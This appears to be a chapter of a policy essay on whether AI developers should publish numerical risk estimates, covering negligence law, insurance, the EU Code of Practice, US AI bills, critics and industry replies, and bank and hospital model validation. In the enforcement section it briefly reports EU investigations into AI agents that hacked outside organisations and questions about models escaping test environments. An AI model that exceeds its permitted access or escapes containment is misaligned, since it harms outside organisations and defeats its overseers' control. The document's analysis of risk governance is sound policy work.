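A written estimate can hurt its author in court. A well-known American test of negligence, which Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, compares the cost of a precaution with the harm it would be expected to prevent. Someone is careless if they skip a precaution when:

cost of the precaution < probability of harm × size of the harm

Suppose a company's own risk model gives a 1% chance of $10 billion in damage, which extra safeguards costing $60 million would prevent. The expected harm is $100 million, more than the safeguards cost, so if the company skipped them, its opponents in court could use its own estimate against it. If the company had only called the risk "low", they would have to establish the probability themselves. But an estimate of 0.1% would make the expected harm $10 million, less than the safeguards cost, which would help the company's defence.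 Courts don't apply the formula mechanically, and a judge may distrust a conveniently small number.

Insurers want numbers for a simpler reason, which is to set premiums. If a policy would pay out $500 million after a disaster, its expected cost is $500,000 a year at a yearly probability of 0.1% and $10 million at 2%. An insurer told only that the risk is "low" might reasonably charge for the higher figure or refuse to sell the policy. A developer with a credible estimate near the bottom of that range could save money by sharing it with the insurer.

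The US Atomic Energy Commission chose not to publish an accident study that had produced alarming results, while nuclear utilities later used risk assessments to win more flexible licences. In the closest documented case among AI companies, Anthropic described its research speed-up more reassuringly in public than in its private report, but the case doesn't show why.

Collman and colleagues suspect that AI companies avoid honest risk estimates because these would discourage investors and lead policymakers to ask whether the companies should be allowed to exist. This is plausible, but they infer it largely from what the companies' policies leave out, and a company that sincerely thought numerical estimates were meaningless would publish the same policy.

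Lobbying provides some further evidence. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026), the journalist Shakeel Hashim criticises a draft law, leaked in October, that Anthropic had been circulating to members of Congress. He considers it much weaker than a bill already before Congress and reads it as a victory for Anthropic's business interests. Although the draft is documented, the motive is Hashim's interpretation.

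### What the European code requires

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", meaning that they could cause harm on a very large scale. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

This threshold is easy to apply, but it is becoming outdated. The independent experts who led the drafting of the safety rules wrote in 2025 that they had expected the rules to cover five to 15 companies. They cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years, many of them far from the most advanced. They asked the European Commission to update the threshold and to consider thresholds based on what models can do.

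Those rules are in a code of practice, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces. Companies that sign the Code must model each systemic risk and estimate its probability and severity, using at least "state-of-the-art" methods. But the estimate may be "quantitative, semi-quantitative, and/or qualitative". The Code's examples include a label such as "moderate", a pair of labels such as "unlikely" and "high", and a percentage range paired with a range of damage in euros. Anthropic's August 2026 table of words would be an acceptable format.

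The Code has stricter documentation rules. Before testing Alder, its developer would have to define measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that the company's model had not reached, and explain how it would use them to decide whether the risk was acceptable. It could go ahead only after deciding that the risk was acceptable. It would then have to send the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, a detailed justification, the conditions under which that justification would fail, and an explanation of how it made the decision. The Code would allow the committee's four-to-one vote, but if members gave weight to a red-teamer's note, they would have to record that they had.

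Two less prominent requirements could improve the numbers over time. A company must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier it has reached so far, and may express the estimate as a probability distribution. This forecast can be shown to be wrong within months, unlike a forecast of catastrophe. The company must also leave a safety margin that allows for weaknesses in its assessments, and the Code suggests that it consider how accurate similar assessments have been. A company that took this suggestion seriously would record its experts' predictions.

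The Code also covers the role of the head of product, who told Alder's committee about a competitor's plans. DG CNECT, the Commission department responsible for digital policy, focuses its *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) on the measure that divides up responsibility for risk, which it considers the part of the Code most in need of clarification. Under that measure, the heads of research and product can be responsible for managing the risks their work creates. But a company that wants to be sure of complying should have those risks monitored by an executive who runs neither research nor products, so that different people represent the commercial and safety interests.

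Signing the Code is voluntary, and a company can meet its duties under the Act in another way. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, following the Code is not conclusive evidence of obeying the Act either. A numerical estimate is therefore optional for now. But if quantitative risk models improve and most large developers adopt them, a company that rates a risk only as "moderate" will find it harder to argue that its methods are "state-of-the-art".

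### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on August 2, 2026. It can evaluate models itself, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, 3% is $600 million. If waiting two months costs $100 million, a purely self-interested company would wait only if it thought releasing early carried at least a one-in-six chance of the full fine. The power to restrict access may be the stronger deterrent, because losing the European market could cost much more than the fine.

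The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. The lawyer Andreas Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that companies whose models pose systemic risk received additional questions about their special duties. By October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) notes that it was unclear whether the AI Act covers models that escape from a test environment. Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) reports that the Commission was still questioning both companies in late November.

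Access to documents may not be enough to judge them. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that companies make many value judgments that look like technical details, and that the Code leaves them to decide how much justification is adequate. For example, when GPT-6 Astra refused a dangerous task in OpenAI's tests, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success because it assumed the model could have done the task.

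The way a company counts refusals can affect whether a model passes a safety threshold. In a hypothetical test, a model completes 40 of 100 dangerous tasks, fails 25 and refuses 35. Its score is 40% if refusals count as failures, 75% if they count as successes and 62% if the company leaves them out. If the threshold is 50%, the model stays below it only when refusals count as failures. OpenAI made a cautious choice and disclosed it, but nothing obliged the company to present it as a choice. Martino Lena wants the AI Office to publish a list of the points at which such decisions arise, so that every company has to explain what it decided at each. Companies would still use their own judgment, but regulators could compare one company's judgments with another's.

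### American laws and bills

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, lets AI companies design their own risk management but requires them to disclose the evidence behind it. It also gives government bodies a role in checking the companies' claims. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the law mainly as a way to produce evidence for later policies. It lists how detailed companies' frameworks should be as one of the questions California still has to settle. Illinois and New York, with its RAISE Act, have followed with similar approaches.

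SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk of contributing to an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in damage. It sets no probability threshold, so a company has to judge for itself whether, for example, a one in 10,000 chance of such an incident is material.

Congress had three serious AI proposals by December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. The bills differ most in who would set the standard. The revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release and, like the FRONTIER Act, relies on independent organisations to do the checking. Under the SAFE AI Act, the government would set the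 standards and place its own evaluators inside companies.

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to imposing a formal limit. It would let the government require companies to set and follow limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on what goes into developing them. A limit on computing power would be a numerical rule, but one on capabilities could be as hard to apply as Anthropic's threshold for automated research.

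| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Numerical estimate of risk | Main demand on the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary way to meet binding duties | Optional | Written method, estimate and justification |
| California's SB 53 | Law | Not required | Written framework of its own design, and disclosure |
| New York's RAISE Act | Law | Not required | Similar to California's |
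| FRONTIER Act, revised | Bill | None mentioned | Independent evaluation |
| MONITOR Act | Bill | None mentioned | Approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | None mentioned | Meeting government standards |

The entries for the three proposals are based on Hashim and colleagues' comparison. The original FRONTIER Act of July 2026 also called for risk-management frameworks and continuing assessments of catastrophic risk, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

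The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against other people. If that liability applied even to careful companies, a high risk estimate would do less damage in court, because the company would have to pay whether or not it had known the risk. The company would then have a stronger reason to estimate the risk accurately, if only to buy enough insurance. Most of the Act's measures would take 18 months to come into force.

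Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) reports that the White House has a nonbinding accord with the leading developers. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed to hire external safety auditors by December 31, with dates in January for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The audits may encourage formal methods more than the parties intended, because an auditor can easily check whether a company followed a written rule but has much less to examine if the company relies on informal discussion among a few sensible people.

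In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined consumer and AI safety groups in asking the Senate to require independent audits and to have the government, rather than the companies, set binding standards. The letter is about who should decide, and a government official could use either a formal risk model or their own judgment.

### Critics of the companies' policies

Some critics object more to the lack of any risk estimate than to who decides. Collman and colleagues, who wrote their critique for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) but speak only for themselves, reviewed policies from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The policies dated from December 2023 to March 2025, and several have since changed. None stated how much risk would be acceptable after safeguards or set out a process for estimating probabilities. Collman and colleagues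 want each policy to describe how the company will produce these numbers, but they don't insist that it include them, since the numbers would need constant updating.

Collman and colleagues mainly object that companies list dangers when they should estimate the total risk. Anthropic's policy promised a compelling case that no danger it had left out posed a substantial risk. It also declined to make commitments about highly persuasive AI, because nobody understood the danger well enough. Collman and colleagues reply that this lack of understanding doesn't justify leaving the danger out, though a well-supported claim that the risk is below some percentage would.

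This is a fair criticism, but estimating the risk from dangers nobody has thought of is difficult. One rough method is to use past surprises. Collman and colleagues describe how the oil industry separates risks it has formally documented from those it has not, and uses accident investigations to document more of them. If an AI company found that three of its last 20 serious incidents had happened in ways missing from its list, it might assume that the list covers 85% of the risk and divide its estimate by 0.85, raising the total by only 18%. But small incidents may be a poor guide to catastrophes, and the correction would be far too small if the worst dangers are the least familiar.

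SaferAI, which developed the quantitative models of cybercrime, also thinks AI companies should learn from older industries. Its researchers have tried to produce the missing estimates, which makes their criticism more practical than MIRI's. Doing so has also made them more cautious about relying on exact figures.

Collman and colleagues cite NASA as a model because it publishes both its estimates of the risk of catastrophic failure and the limits that would make it stop. NASA is an awkward example, because its managers once badly underestimated the shuttle's risk. But their estimate could be challenged, which is one of the things the critics want. Feynman showed that the number was absurd, which would have been harder if the managers had merely called the shuttle safe. Collman and colleagues respond to the objection that outsiders would attack any figure a company published by saying that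 allowing such challenges is largely why companies should publish.

### The industry's answer

The Frontier Model Forum gives several reasons why companies' risk estimates are mostly qualitative. Nuclear engineers can often start from recorded failure rates for parts, but AI companies have little such history, so their numbers are often just experts' estimates. People can also use a general-purpose model for almost anything, while a reactor has one purpose. Companies' policies have to cover abilities that no model has yet. And much of the danger comes from deliberate misuse, whereas aviation safety deals mainly with accidents.

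The last reason is the most persuasive. Unlike a failing pump, an attacker looks for the weakest point in a safety system, so past failure rates may be a poor guide to the next attempt. The shortage of data is a weaker reason to prefer labels to numbers. If a company doesn't know whether the chance of a disaster is 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000, it doesn't know whether the chance is "low" either, and a wide range would express that uncertainty better than a label. The Forum's members also benefit from the flexibility of labels. That doesn't make their reasons wrong, but it is a reason to want them checked.

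The Forum accepts that companies should not decide alone how much risk the benefits of AI justify. It says this decision requires public debate and suitable institutions. A risk model cannot determine the acceptable level of risk, because even a perfect estimate of ten expected deaths a year would leave open whether ten is too many.

### Banks and hospitals

Organisations that buy or use predictive systems must also decide whether to trust them, usually with far more data. American banks have had formal guidance on this for longer than most. In 2011 two federal bank regulators, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, issued guidance on managing the risk that a bank's own models are wrong. It called for people who had not built a model to challenge its assumptions, and for banks to keep comparing its predictions with what happened.

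The guidance also covered some expert judgment, since a method whose inputs came entirely from experts could count as a model if it produced a number. Regulators expected banks to track how often staff overrode a model, and treated frequent overrides, or overrides that consistently improved the results, as a sign that the model might need rebuilding. This is a sensible way to handle Meehl's broken-leg cases, because staff can depart from the formula while the bank checks whether doing so helps.

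Banks can check their models against outcomes because borrowers default often enough. Suppose a model predicts that 2% of 10,000 borrowers will default. If the defaults are independent, the bank should see roughly 170 to 230. If it sees 300, the model is almost certainly wrong. A developer that estimates a one-in-1,000 yearly chance of catastrophe will have too few events to check its estimate this way. It could still adopt the banks' practice of independent challenge, for example by asking someone who didn't design Alder's scoring rule to explain why the cut-off is 1.5.

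Hospitals also have plenty of outcome data but use it less consistently. Nong and colleagues (2025) analysed survey data from American hospitals and found that local testing of predictive models was uneven. Hospitals were more likely to have checked a model's accuracy on their own patients than its bias. Some hospitals lack the staff and money for testing, and a busy hospital may assume that the supplier has already done it.

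That assumption can lead to serious mistakes. De Dombal's program for diagnosing abdominal pain was much less accurate in the later eight-centre trial than it had been in Leeds. A hospital that relied on the Leeds results would have badly overestimated the program's accuracy, but could have discovered this within months by running its own trial. The quality of the available evidence therefore can't fully explain the difference between banks and hospitals; banks also had supervisors who asked to see the tests.

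The EU plans to regulate many such uses directly but has postponed the rules. Requirements for certain high-risk AI systems will now apply from December 2027, and those for high-risk systems built into regulated products from August 2028, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

### How a firm might choose a model

A firm that wants a model to sort insurance claims can compare public benchmark scores, test the candidates on its own past claims, or let a few employees try them for a week. Benchmark scores are easy to look up, but the benchmarks may not resemble the firm's work. An informal trial uses the real work and may reveal a fault that no benchmark covers, as when OpenAI's testers noticed something wrong with GPT-4o. But employees may prefer the model that writes most pleasantly.

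The firm's own test is closest to what Meehl would recommend, provided it is large enough. Suppose one model sorts 170 of 200 past claims correctly and another sorts 160 of a different 200. The first model's accuracy is 5 percentage points higher, but the 95% range for the difference runs from about −2 to 12 points. With 5,000 claims for each model and the same accuracy, the range narrows to between 3.5 and 6.5 points. A large insurer could collect that many claims in weeks and find out which model is more accurate, while a committee might debate the question for months.

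Such tests reward developers for models that sort claims well, but put little pressure on developers to estimate the risk of a catastrophe, because a claims department can't observe that risk and most of the victims would be people who never bought the model.
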